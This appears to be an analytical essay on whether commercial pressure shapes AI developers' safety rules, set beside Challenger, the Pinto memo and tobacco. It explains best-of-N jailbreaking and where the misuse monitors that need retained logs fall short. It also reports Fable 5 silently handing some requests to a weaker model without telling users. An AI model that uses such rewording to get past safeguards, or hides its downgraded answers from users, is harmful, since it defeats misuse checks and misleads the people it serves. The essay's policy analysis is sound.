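Organisations can also take dangerous risks under commercial pressure without anyone choosing to trade safety for money. A fault in the space shuttle Challenger's solid rocket boosters caused it to break apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The evening before the launch, engineers at the boosters' supplier had advised against launching in unusually cold weather.

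NASA is a government agency, but it ran the shuttle partly as a business. To win funding from Congress, it had promised that the shuttle would largely pay for itself by carrying satellites and experiments for customers. More flights meant more income, so many people concluded that NASA's managers had known about the danger and put the schedule first.

Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* quotes the sociologist Diane Vaughan as saying that, judging by the official report, "it looked like you had amoral, calculating managers". She changed her mind after studying interviews, testimony and more than 200,000 documents from NASA and its contractors. *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (Vaughan, 1998) traces the decisions about the shuttle's boosters back to 1977.

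The shuttle's boosters sometimes came back from a flight damaged. Each time, the engineers treated the damage as a new danger, looked for the cause, fixed it, and calculated that the boosters could tolerate that much damage. The next few flights usually went well. When damage appeared again, the engineers compared it with what they had already accepted, so the limit gradually rose. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. Senior officials reviewed every launch, but the shuttle had 60 million parts and they relied on the same engineers to tell them which ones were dangerous.

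Money mattered throughout. The engineers did not fully understand why the boosters worked, but concern about cost and the schedule discouraged them from asking for the long halt in flights needed to find out. On the evening before the launch, the contractor's engineers hurried to reach a decision before expensive launch preparations began at midnight, and they sent out their charts without checking them together. NASA's managers found errors in the charts and challenged the engineers harshly. During a break in the conference call, the contractor's own managers overruled the engineers, and people at the two other sites did not learn that the engineers still objected.

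After the Challenger accident, two investigators compared the temperature at every previous launch with the damage to the boosters and found a clear relationship. This comparison would have stopped the launch, and the engineers had the data for it, but nobody thought to make it.

Vaughan argues that the managers followed NASA's rules, although the presidential commission that investigated the accident thought they had broken some. It is hard to be sure from official records what people were thinking, because engineers and managers write them partly to show that they followed procedure. But her explanation doesn't require anyone to have been indifferent to the astronauts, and it accounts for nine years of small decisions better than a single reckless choice would.

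She also does not deny that commercial pressure contributed to the accident. Congress and NASA's leaders had made flights a source of income years earlier, and the engineers worked with the consequences. The motive claim is probably false for the engineers, since they were not trying to protect revenue. The dependence claim may well be true, because a better-funded programme could have paused for tests. Similarly, an AI company's employees could truthfully say that they never thought about sales when they approved a model, even if the company would have tested it for longer had it not needed the money.

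Careful calculation may be fairly rare in organisational misconduct. Vaughan cites a review of 17 cases by the criminologist Peter Grabosky, who found evidence that people had carefully weighed costs and benefits in only two. His cases involved public bodies, so the proportion may differ for companies. The review may also have missed some calculation, because people who weigh up the benefits of breaking a rule have good reason not to write it down.

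### What did the Ford Pinto memo calculate?

Ford is the usual example of a company that did write the calculation down. In the popular version, Ford rushed the Pinto, a cheap small car, to market although its own tests showed that the fuel tank could rupture in a rear-end collision. Executives then calculated, the story goes, that compensating victims would cost less than an $11 repair to each car, and they left the tank as it was. The law professor Richard Epstein, writing about Ford's criminal trial in Indiana, lists similar allegations from the time, including undue haste to sell a car that weighed less than 2,000 pounds and cost less than $2,000.

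The memo is real, and its arithmetic is as blunt as its reputation suggests:

| | Number | Value of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the repair | 12.5 million vehicles | $11 | $137.5 million |
| Deaths avoided | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burns avoided | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles avoided | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |

The benefits add up to about $49.5 million, so on these figures the repair was not worth making. But the law professor Gary Schwartz showed in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that the memo covered cars and light trucks from all manufacturers, not the Pinto's fuel tank, and dealt with fuel leaks after rollovers rather than rear-end collisions. Ford prepared it in 1973 for the federal safety regulator, which was considering a new rule and had itself put the cost of a death at about $200,000. The Pinto had by then been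 on sale for about three years, so nobody could have used the memo to design it.

Ford may well have weighed cost against safety when it designed the Pinto, though the famous memo is not evidence that it did. The Indiana jury acquitted Ford in 1980, but in 1981 a California appeals court upheld punitive damages against the company in another Pinto case. The court cited evidence that Ford had known from crash tests that the tank was weak and had put off inexpensive improvements to save money.

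Ford also had to decide whether to recall Pintos it had already sold. Dennis Gioia was its recall coordinator in the early stages of the case and did not start a recall. In *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics* (Gioia, 1992), he tries to explain why. He describes himself as a child of the 1960s who had high principles, wore his hair long and thought that business treated society with disdain, so he was not an obvious amoral calculator when he joined Ford.

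Gioia explains that he worked from scripts, which are mental routines that tell people what kind of situation they are in and what to do. His job felt like one emergency after another, and a script helped him decide quickly which reports needed attention. Such scripts usually leave out moral considerations. Gioia doubts the assumption, common in theories of ethical decisions, that people notice a moral dilemma when they face one. He thinks his actions were legal, and probably ethical by the standards of the time, but he is less sure that they were moral.

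Gioia had an obvious interest in an explanation that makes him look thoughtless rather than callous, and he can speak only about the recall, not about why Ford built the tank as it did. In the popular story, the car's design, a memo for a regulator and the delayed recall are all one cold decision, but different people made these choices at different times.

Someone may one day leak a spreadsheet in which an AI company compares the cost of a safeguard with the cost of the lawsuits it would prevent. To use it as evidence of motive, researchers would need to know when the company made it, which product and risk it covers, and whether the people who decided about the safeguard saw it.

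### When have executives known what they were doing?

Vaughan describes Gilbert Geis's 1967 study of American makers of heavy electrical equipment, whose executives secretly agreed on prices. Geis quoted executives who said they had known that this was illegal and harmed the public. They were also following the habits of their industry, so they did not see their behaviour as abnormal. Normalisation can therefore make people comfortable with a calculated offence, as well as stop them from noticing a danger.

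The tobacco industry's internal documents, which became public through leaks and lawsuits, are harder to explain away. In 1963 the general counsel of Brown & Williamson, an American cigarette maker, wrote that nicotine was addictive and that the company's business was selling it. In 1994 the company's chief executive told Congress that he believed nicotine was not addictive. A 1969 company memo described doubt about the harms of smoking as its product, because doubt was the best way to compete with what the public had learned. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the major American cigarette companies had spent decades deceiving the public about the dangers of smoking.

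These documents are much better evidence of motive than the Pinto memo. They concern the companies' own product, they date from the period when the companies were misleading the public, and the 1969 memo connects the message to sales. Comparable evidence against an AI developer would be an internal assessment describing a model as more dangerous than the company said publicly, with messages showing that the company softened the public version to protect sales.

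Both industries also had a lot of money at stake. Price-fixing increased revenue on every order, and cigarette makers stood to lose much of their market if smokers believed the evidence. Few AI usage rules affect revenue as much or as visibly.

### Which AI policy decisions could companies learn to optimise?

Defenders of the profit-maximising model reply that companies choose well when the stakes are large, the decision recurs often and they quickly see the result. The retail evidence partly supports them. A chain would probably notice if all its prices were 10% too low, but it could easily miss a $16 million loss spread over many stores and thousands of products. There is also some evidence that managers take fewer risks when more is at stake.

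The airline fits this reply less well. It changes the price of a typical flight nine times and sees the bookings immediately, yet it relies on a program that has hardly changed in decades. Repetition seems to have helped each department learn to work around the program, but not to have helped the airline replace it. Companies learn from the options they try, so the Indian firms could not tell from their own accounts how much they would gain from practices they had never used.

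AI companies' policy decisions differ widely in these respects. The table gives a rough judgement of each.

| Decision | Money at stake | How often it recurs | When the company sees the effect on revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| How readily a chatbot refuses ordinary requests | Moderate | With every new model or update | Within days or weeks |
| Contract terms for large customers | Large for each contract | Many times a year | Within months |
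| A ban on one kind of use, such as political campaigning | Usually small | Every year or two | Hard to separate from other changes |
| Delaying a company's main model | Very large | Rarely | Lost sales soon, but avoided harm perhaps never |
| Supporting a law that would bind the whole industry | Possibly very large | Rarely | After years |

Companies most plausibly make careful commercial calculations about refusals and contract terms, where they can compare many similar cases and correct mistakes. But a minor ban could last for years because nobody has checked what it costs. Executives will think hard about whether to delay a model, but they have few earlier delays to compare it with, so even a company that cares only about profit could easily get it wrong.

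Companies can also learn the wrong lesson from quick feedback when the harm is rare. Suppose a developer can save $40 million on each release by shortening its safety tests, but this adds a 2% chance of an incident that would cost it $5 billion. The added risk has an expected cost of $100 million per release, so the shortcut loses $60 million on average. But the chance of ten releases without such an incident is about 82% (0.98^10), so most companies that took the shortcut ten times would save $400 million and see no incident. Like the engineers who watched the shuttle return safely, they would have growing evidence that the risk was acceptable.

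## What do business customers want, and which AI rules have they changed?

When a safety rule gets in their way, business customers quickly complain to the AI developer's sales staff, put off buying a new model or send their work to a rival. Anthropic, which depends heavily on these customers, has relaxed several rules that affected them. The best-documented case began in June 2026, when the company started keeping 30 days of data from some customers despite having agreed in their contracts to keep none. Anthropic expected the rule to hurt its business but imposed it anyway, then softened it within three months. Customers' demands explain much of the softening, but not why the company imposed the rule.

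### How easily can business customers leave?

Two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and neither was bound by a long-term contract, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing*. In the first nine months of 2026, the five largest customers together provided the same share, so the company had become less dependent on any one customer. But *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) adds that many customers could still reduce or cancel their spending at any time.

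Most business customers can cut their spending without cancelling anything. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that customers who paid by usage brought in about $3.8 billion of Anthropic's $4.6 billion in revenue in 2025. If a bank that pays by usage sends a tenth of its requests to another company's model, Anthropic earns less from it that day. Anthropic can't cut its costs as fast, because it has to pay for much of its computing power whether or not anyone uses it.

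The cloud companies that resell Claude have some influence too. Amazon and Google handled 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025. Together with Microsoft, they handled 48% in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. The cloud companies bill their customers directly, so a hospital that buys Claude through Amazon can complain to Amazon, which also offers its own models.

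However, few large customers seem to have wanted to leave. The Indian Express reports that by September 2026, the customers Anthropic had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much, even after accounting for those who left. In June, the investment research firm PitchBook (2026) had estimated that existing customers were spending only 1.4 times as much. It also thought contracts made Anthropic's revenue more secure than that of consumer AI companies. The prospectus suggests that contracts matter less than PitchBook thought, since many customers could have left but bought more instead.

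A customer's threat to leave is therefore most credible when a rival's model is about as good. Customers became more likely to have such an alternative during 2026. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models had a weak period in the third quarter, when people disliked several of its releases and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra.

OpenAI has been less exposed to this kind of pressure. *Anthropic, 2028'de 70 milyar dolar gelir hedefliyor*, an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, reports a forecast that OpenAI would earn $1.8 billion in 2025 from selling access to its models, about 14% of its expected revenue. That figure excludes business subscriptions to ChatGPT, so it understates what businesses pay OpenAI. In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing, so outsiders did not get a comparable list of how much its largest customers spend.

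### What do these customers ask for?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that businesses want models they can control, so safety work also helps the company sell. This is plausible for many everyday failures. A retailer that lets a model handle refunds wants it to follow the refund policy, and a law firm wants a model that doesn't invent cases. When the model fails, the customer usually finds out and pays for the mistake, so even a company that cared only about revenue would work hard on these problems.

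Customers also care a lot about price. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes Matt Rogers, head of the start-up Mill, who sees a growing risk that businesses will switch to cheaper models. It also reports that a company accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. A customer with that problem may want a spending limit more than another safeguard.

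Surveys of buyers give a slightly different picture, though AI companies' investors pay for some of them. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, surveyed about 150 technical decision-makers in 2025. Only 11% had changed supplier in the previous year, and those who changed models cared more about performance than price. Menlo had an interest in showing that businesses stay with a good model, so its survey is weak evidence of how much they care about price.

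Regulated companies also want to control who holds their data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes what more than 100 customers told the company. If a bank lets a new supplier store its data, it may have to notify its own clients, amend contracts and audit the supplier. Some customers also have strict rules about who may read privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, so they want their own trained staff to review anything suspicious. Anthropic published these comments to promote a new product and chose which to include, but the obligations they describe are ordinary for a bank or law firm.

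### Would customers pay to protect other people?

Amodei's argument works less well for catastrophic misuse. A customer can see whether a model follows instructions, but will probably never know that a safeguard stopped a stranger from using the same model to attack a power station. Most of the benefit of such a safeguard goes to people who are not customers.

Suppose Anthropic proposes a monitoring rule that would cost a bank $50,000 a year in legal work. The rule would reduce the bank's expected losses from misuse by $20,000 a year and everyone else's by $500,000. The rule is clearly worth having, but the bank would lose $30,000 a year by accepting it, so its managers might well ask for an exemption even if they approve of the rule in principle.

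The bank might also benefit if Anthropic monitored other customers, because criminals could use another customer's account to attack the bank. Each bank would then want an exemption for itself while the other banks are still monitored. If every bank gets an exemption, they may all end up worse off than if none had asked for one.

The interests of customers and outsiders partly overlap. Anthropic says some of the misuse it has seen involved logins stolen from business customers, which are hard to detect without monitoring. A bank has good reason to want to know if a criminal is using its account. *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos* reproduces endorsements from the security chiefs of the software company Databricks and the payments company Stripe, which appeared on Anthropic's help page when the company began requiring data retention. Commercial incentives can therefore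 support some protection against misuse, but probably less than the danger to other people would justify.

### Why did Anthropic exempt business services from its high-risk rules?

The August 2025 update that narrowed Anthropic's ban on political content also limited its high-risk requirements to outputs that consumers see, excluding dealings between businesses. The requirements covered uses of Claude in areas such as law, finance and employment. Customers had to have a person oversee the model's work and had to disclose that they were using AI.

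Anthropic called the change a clarification and explained that business use of Claude had expanded. In the same update, it rewrote its rules on police use and said the new wording did not change what the company allowed. It gave no such assurance about the high-risk requirements. It said user feedback had contributed to the update as a whole, without mentioning any complaint about these requirements. Business customers had an obvious reason to want the exemption, but the announcement doesn't show that they asked for it.

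The exemption could affect people who never use Claude. For example, a recruitment firm might use Claude to rank 400 job applicants for an employer. Because the firm sends the ranking to another business, on a plain reading it no longer has to have a person check the ranking or disclose that AI produced it. An unfair ranking would harm the applicants. A website that uses Claude to give the same applicants career advice would still have to meet both requirements.

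The exemption also has a reasonable defence. Employers have lawyers, must obey discrimination law and can refuse to pay for poor work, while consumers are easier to mislead. If Anthropic believed these pressures protected applicants well enough, it gave up little safety. The exemption therefore suggests a commercial motive only if the old safeguards gave useful protection in dealings between businesses. Even then the evidence would be fairly weak, because a safety-minded company might also decide that the benefit was too modest to justify keeping them.

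The rest of the update also suited business customers. Anthropic added explicit bans on breaking into computers and networks, but still let customers look for weaknesses with the owner's consent, as security firms do. Few legitimate businesses would mind these bans, while many would find the rule that Anthropic loosened inconvenient. The sales explanation predicts this pattern, but a company might have made the same changes simply because it considered hacking more dangerous than an unchecked business report.

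### Why did Anthropic start keeping business customers' data?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, after withholding models of this class from the public because of their skill at hacking. To use Fable 5, business customers with zero data retention had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the rule applied on every platform, including Amazon's and Google's, but did not cover the company's less capable models. Forrester advised security teams in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* that the rule overrode earlier zero-retention agreements.

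Anthropic's reason was that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker rewords a forbidden request hundreds of times in the hope that one version will get through. If each version has a 0.5% chance of succeeding, 500 versions have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.995^500). A system can detect this repetition only if it keeps records of earlier requests instead of discarding each one after checking it.

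Anthropic's staff could not read conversations by default, and approved reviewers could open them only through a process that recorded each access. But if Anthropic's systems flagged content, the company could keep it for up to two years, as *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out. Even a small chance that a stranger will read a document can be a serious problem for a law firm that has promised its clients confidentiality.

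Many businesses declined to use Fable 5, according to the same article. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on secret puzzles, also declined to run its verified tests on the model because Anthropic would have kept the questions. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft, which resells Claude, restricted its own employees' use of the new models.

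In a risk report published in August, Anthropic acknowledged that the rule would be unpopular. It wrote that the decision posed "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not do the same, but that it considered retention essential for preventing sophisticated attacks (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). By Anthropic's account, then, the rule comes close to being a diagnostic case, in which safety and commercial incentives conflict.

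The passage would be better evidence if Anthropic had written it before the decision. It appeared about two months after the rule took effect. Customers had already complained by then, and a company in that position has reason to present an unpopular policy as a sacrifice. But Anthropic wrote that it had "recently announced" a plan to require retention, which suggests that it drafted the passage near the launch. Anthropic could also easily have foreseen that customers who had negotiated zero retention would object to losing it.

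Whether the rule was a sacrifice also depends on what Anthropic would have done without it. Suppose Fable would have earned $2 billion in its first three months without retention and $1.7 billion with it. Anthropic gave up $300 million if it would have released the model anyway, but if it would have kept the model off the market, the rule allowed it to earn $1.7 billion. Anthropic's explanation fits the first possibility better, because the company said Fable's other safeguards made a wide release possible and described retention as an additional precaution.

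Anthropic also had some commercial reasons to keep records, though it denied wanting the data for training. A major attack carried out with Fable could bring lawsuits and new regulation, and logs might help the company catch rivals trying to copy its model. These benefits could have covered part of the cost, but there is no sign that Anthropic expected them to cover all of it. Of the changes that affected business customers, this one is the best evidence that something other than revenue influenced the company's rules.

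### What did customers get in return for their complaints?

At the start of September, Anthropic announced a replacement called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers store their records in their own cloud accounts and encrypt them with their own keys. Anthropic's software scans recent activity for signs of stolen logins or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. It sends any warning to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. The 30-day period remains, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans to Tweak Data Retention Rules After Enterprise Concerns* notes, but Anthropic no longer has to hold the data or have its employees review it.

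The customers who shaped this system were powerful as a group. Anthropic says it consulted a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. It also worked with an association whose members include the security chiefs of the largest US banks. These companies could each be influential without accounting for 10% of Anthropic's revenue. Banks have similar duties of confidentiality, so a rule that one can't accept is likely to be a problem for most of the others. Wells Fargo's security chief, Munish Kumar Sharma, said his bank had helped design the safeguards because the industry needed them, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

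The new system may preserve most of the benefit of monitoring for a customer like Wells Fargo, where the main danger is a criminal with a stolen login or a dishonest employee. It would be much less useful if the customer itself were the attacker, because a criminal group that set up a company to buy access would receive the warning about its own behaviour. The system's usefulness therefore depends heavily on which customers Anthropic accepts, and on technical details that the company had not explained when it announced the system.

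Anthropic's temporary arrangement is more revealing. The new safeguards were not due to be widely available until later in the autumn, and until then the company offered eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. In August it had called retention essential to detect attacks spread over many requests, yet a few weeks later it let some customers use the newer model without retention. This was also a diagnostic case, but this time Anthropic gave priority to its customers.

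Anthropic may have thought these customers were unlikely to misuse the model and that a few months of reduced monitoring was an acceptable risk. If so, it could have exempted them in June. Between June and September, it learned how many customers objected and saw OpenAI offer them an alternative. The change is good evidence for the dependence claim, because the rule had become more expensive to keep while the danger Anthropic described had not decreased.

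Nobody outside Anthropic can say how much the rule cost. The company's revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second and $16.8 billion in the third, so quarterly growth fell from almost 150% to 45%. Mowshowitz lists several possible reasons for the slowdown: data retention, which Anthropic discusses in its S-1, weaker models, competition from OpenAI and seasonal changes in demand. Even a loss of about $340 million from the retention rule, or 2% of third-quarter revenue, would be hard to detect in these figures.

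### Why did OpenAI keep its promise not to store data?

On 19 August 2026, OpenAI promised to keep offering zero data retention on its most capable models. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), it agreed with Anthropic that some serious risks become visible only over several interactions, and acknowledged that its existing safety systems for zero-retention customers judged each interaction separately. To address this, it previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to find patterns of misuse without letting OpenAI's staff see any prompts.

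OpenAI's Private Safety Processing works much like Anthropic's replacement. The software scans records that the customer holds, or that OpenAI encrypts and stores without giving its staff the keys. It reports only the type of activity it finds. When the two companies announced their plans, neither had explained in detail how its software could read data that its employees could not.

The companies differed most in what they did before such a system was ready. Both believed that checking requests one at a time would miss some attacks. Anthropic removed zero retention and then looked for a way to restore it, while OpenAI kept it and worked on a way to catch those attacks. OpenAI's decision also helps test the commercial explanation, because by its own account it was selling powerful models without a kind of monitoring that would have made them safer. The decision fits a commercial motive, but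 OpenAI may also have thought that customers' privacy was worth the risk, or that its other safeguards were adequate.

Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* (2026) describes OpenAI's announcement as a competitive move against Anthropic. The timing supports this, although PYMNTS reports that Anthropic had already been working with regulated customers on its own alternative for months. Customers' complaints probably led Anthropic to design the new system, and competition from OpenAI may have made it more urgent to offer those customers something before the system was ready.

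Anthropic depended much more than OpenAI on selling access to its models, yet it imposed the stricter condition. We would expect the opposite if dependence on business customers determined these rules. Sales could still explain the difference if Anthropic, having just released an unusually capable model, expected customers to put up with more, while OpenAI wanted to win business back. Axios reports that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in number of business customers in April, according to data from the payments company Ramp. But the sales explanation is hard to test if it predicts leniency both from the company that needs customers more and from the one that needs them less. Its defenders would have to specify in advance when a strong market position makes a company stricter.

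### Who may use Fable to build other AI systems?

Fable 5 also launched with limits on helping customers develop advanced AI. A less capable model would answer some researchers' requests for this kind of help, and Anthropic would not tell them. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company disclosed this in the model's system card, a 319-page document about the model's safety.

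AI researchers objected that this would slow down their work. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, suggested a different way to slow down AI systems that improve themselves. He wrote that the company with the best model should stop using it for its own frontier research, and that everyone else should have access to it.

Anthropic changed the policy the day after the release. It said users would now see when an older model, Opus 4.8, was answering, and developers who reached Fable through their own software would get a reason for any refusal. It apologised for making the wrong trade-off. But it kept the limits, and said they did not affect the vast majority of programming and machine-learning work.

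Anthropic lost little by giving way on secrecy, and secret downgrades were bad for business anyway. A company that pays for Fable and tests it for a particular job needs to know which model produced the results. Forrester also warned security teams about silent downgrades. Anthropic had said that Fable's separate safeguards for hacking, biology and chemistry diverted fewer than 5% of sessions to the older model. For a customer with 20,000 sessions a week, that could still mean several hundred diverted sessions a week.

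Secrecy may have had some safety value, because users who don't know they have triggered a safeguard have less reason to try to get around it. Anthropic gave up that secrecy to satisfy its critics. However, Quiroz-Gutierrez does not mention any large customer that threatened to leave, and Anthropic may have cared more about its reputation among researchers. The concession was too small to reveal much about Anthropic's motives.

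The limits that remained served Anthropic's commercial interests as well as its stated aims, so they do not show which of the two motivated the company. Anthropic cited national security, giving the example of stopping foreign adversaries from using Claude to optimise their chips. It also cited its terms of service, which ban customers from using its models to build competing AI systems. Both a company worried about dangerous AI research and one worried about competitors would want such limits.

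Howard's proposal would have been a much better test. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as saying that using AI to improve AI is central to Anthropic's business plan, and that the company expects to lose to rivals if it fails at this. Giving up the use of Fable in its own frontier research would therefore have been very expensive. Anthropic's refusal would not show that its safety concerns are insincere, because it could reasonably expect less careful companies to continue. But customers had to accept a restriction that Anthropic did not apply to itself.

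### Can a company sell its most dangerous models safely?

Anthropic also sells different versions of a model to different customers. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards, especially for hacking and biology. The public can buy Fable. At release, Mythos was available only to the US government, approved biology researchers and members of Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected organisations access to Anthropic's most advanced models. One member, the financial technology company FIS, uses those models to test its systems for weaknesses.

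This kind of tiered access reduces the conflict between sales and safety. Suppose security firms would pay $300 million a year for a model that can break into computers, while other customers would pay $5 billion for one that can't. Selling only the restricted version would lose the developer the $300 million, and selling only the unrestricted version would earn more but make serious misuse much more likely. If the developer checks who its customers are, it can sell both and take in $5.3 billion, minus the cost of the checks.

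Tiers would appeal to both a profit-seeking company and a safety-minded one, so we can infer little about motive from their existence. We could learn more from how a company treats a customer that would pay a lot but narrowly fails the checks, or from whether it tightens the checks after finding that they are easy to evade.

Checking customers' identities is harder when cloud companies resell a model. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its customer verification varies by access channel, which may limit its ability to keep out malicious users, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Almost half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud companies. To require the same strict identity checks everywhere, it would need the agreement of these partners, which already have their own customers and sign-up procedures and sell competing models.

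## What happened when the Pentagon asked for fewer restrictions?

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The government then tried to cut the company off from federal agencies and defence contractors. It had threatened to do this before Anthropic refused, so expected government sales can't explain the decision, although concern for its reputation or its staff may have contributed. OpenAI and Google accepted looser terms. Their motives are harder to infer, because agreeing was good for business and also fitted their stated beliefs.

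### What had Anthropic already allowed the military to do?

Anthropic's usage policy lets the company adapt its restrictions for some government customers to fit an agency's public mission and legal powers. Anthropic must first judge that the limits left in the contract, together with other safeguards, are enough to prevent serious harm, and an agency can't invoke the exception itself. When Anthropic introduced the exception in 2024, it gave foreign intelligence analysis as an example of a use it could allow and kept its bans on weapons design, domestic surveillance and malicious hacking.

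The Pentagon's version later became much looser. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the rules in force in January 2026 allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection as well as analysis. They still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

The military had used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025. That July the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon did not object to the two remaining limits at the time, and gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic could not see how the military used the model and had no technical means of enforcing the limits, so they were only promises in a contract.

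Anthropic had therefore already loosened its rules for an important customer, as the sales explanation predicts. The dispute was about the two restrictions it would not give up.

### How did the negotiations break down?

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, discussed adding Claude to its AI platform, GenAI.mil. It asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause into all its AI contracts, so Anthropic was asking for an exception to a general rule.

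*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) gives a different reason for each limit. Amodei argued that the law on surveillance had not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a powerful model could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human, mostly because current models are too unreliable. He thought such weapons might one day be vital to national defence, and said Anthropic had offered to help make them more reliable.

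The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in either use but wanted to be free to use AI for all lawful purposes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He said Anthropic's restrictions could endanger military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, gave a more specific reason. According to a March ruling reposted online as *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, he said Anthropic's leaders stated at a meeting on 4 December that the department would have to call them for permission if it ever needed an exception. A military commander could reasonably object to needing permission in an emergency. Anthropic replied that it had offered contract language giving up any role in military decisions.

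If the Pentagon really had no interest in these uses, the two limits would hardly have restricted it, and Anthropic would have gained little safety by keeping them. Both sides seem to have cared more about who had the right to set the limits.

On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other federal agency. He also said he might force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies' output for national defence. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February and pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other,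 because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months for departments such as the Pentagon to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Government lawyers later admitted in court that his ban on contractors had no legal effect.

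Hegseth formally made the designation on 3 March. He relied partly on a law that Congress had written with foreign spies and saboteurs in mind, and the government had never before applied the designation to an American company. The day after Hegseth signed it, Michael wrote to Amodei about their latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

### Where does the dispute stand?

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. Lin (2026) said the Pentagon could still stop using Claude and choose another supplier. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and found that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings outsiders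 can't inspect, and its case rested on distrust of Anthropic.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., considered the other law and on 8 April declined to suspend the designation while the case continued. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* quotes the judges as weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with military supply during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

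The difference between the laws explains much of the disagreement. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the law in the California case covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", whereas the law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. The majority in Washington decided that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, even if the developer means well. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought this reading would let the government blacklist any contractor that enforced restrictions the government disliked.

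The courts also disagreed about why the government had acted. Lin found that officials wanted to make an example of a critic, while the majority in Washington thought the officials were responding to the contract dispute. Neither court had to decide why Anthropic refused. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as having "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions", but the judges said this only to explain that intentions did not matter legally.

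On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

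Meanwhile, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its systems and from its contractors' work for it. The designation does not stop other agencies from buying Claude, or contractors from using it in unrelated work. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Michael defended the label on television on 20 November. He said Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and software for managing battles. Those restrictions are much broader than the two in the court record, so his description is weak evidence of what Anthropic had refused.

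### How much money did Anthropic risk?

The agreement was small for Anthropic. Its $200 million maximum, spread evenly over two years, would equal about 2% of the company's 2025 revenue each year. But Anthropic expected its government business to grow quickly, and the threatened ban could also drive away private customers.

| When | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
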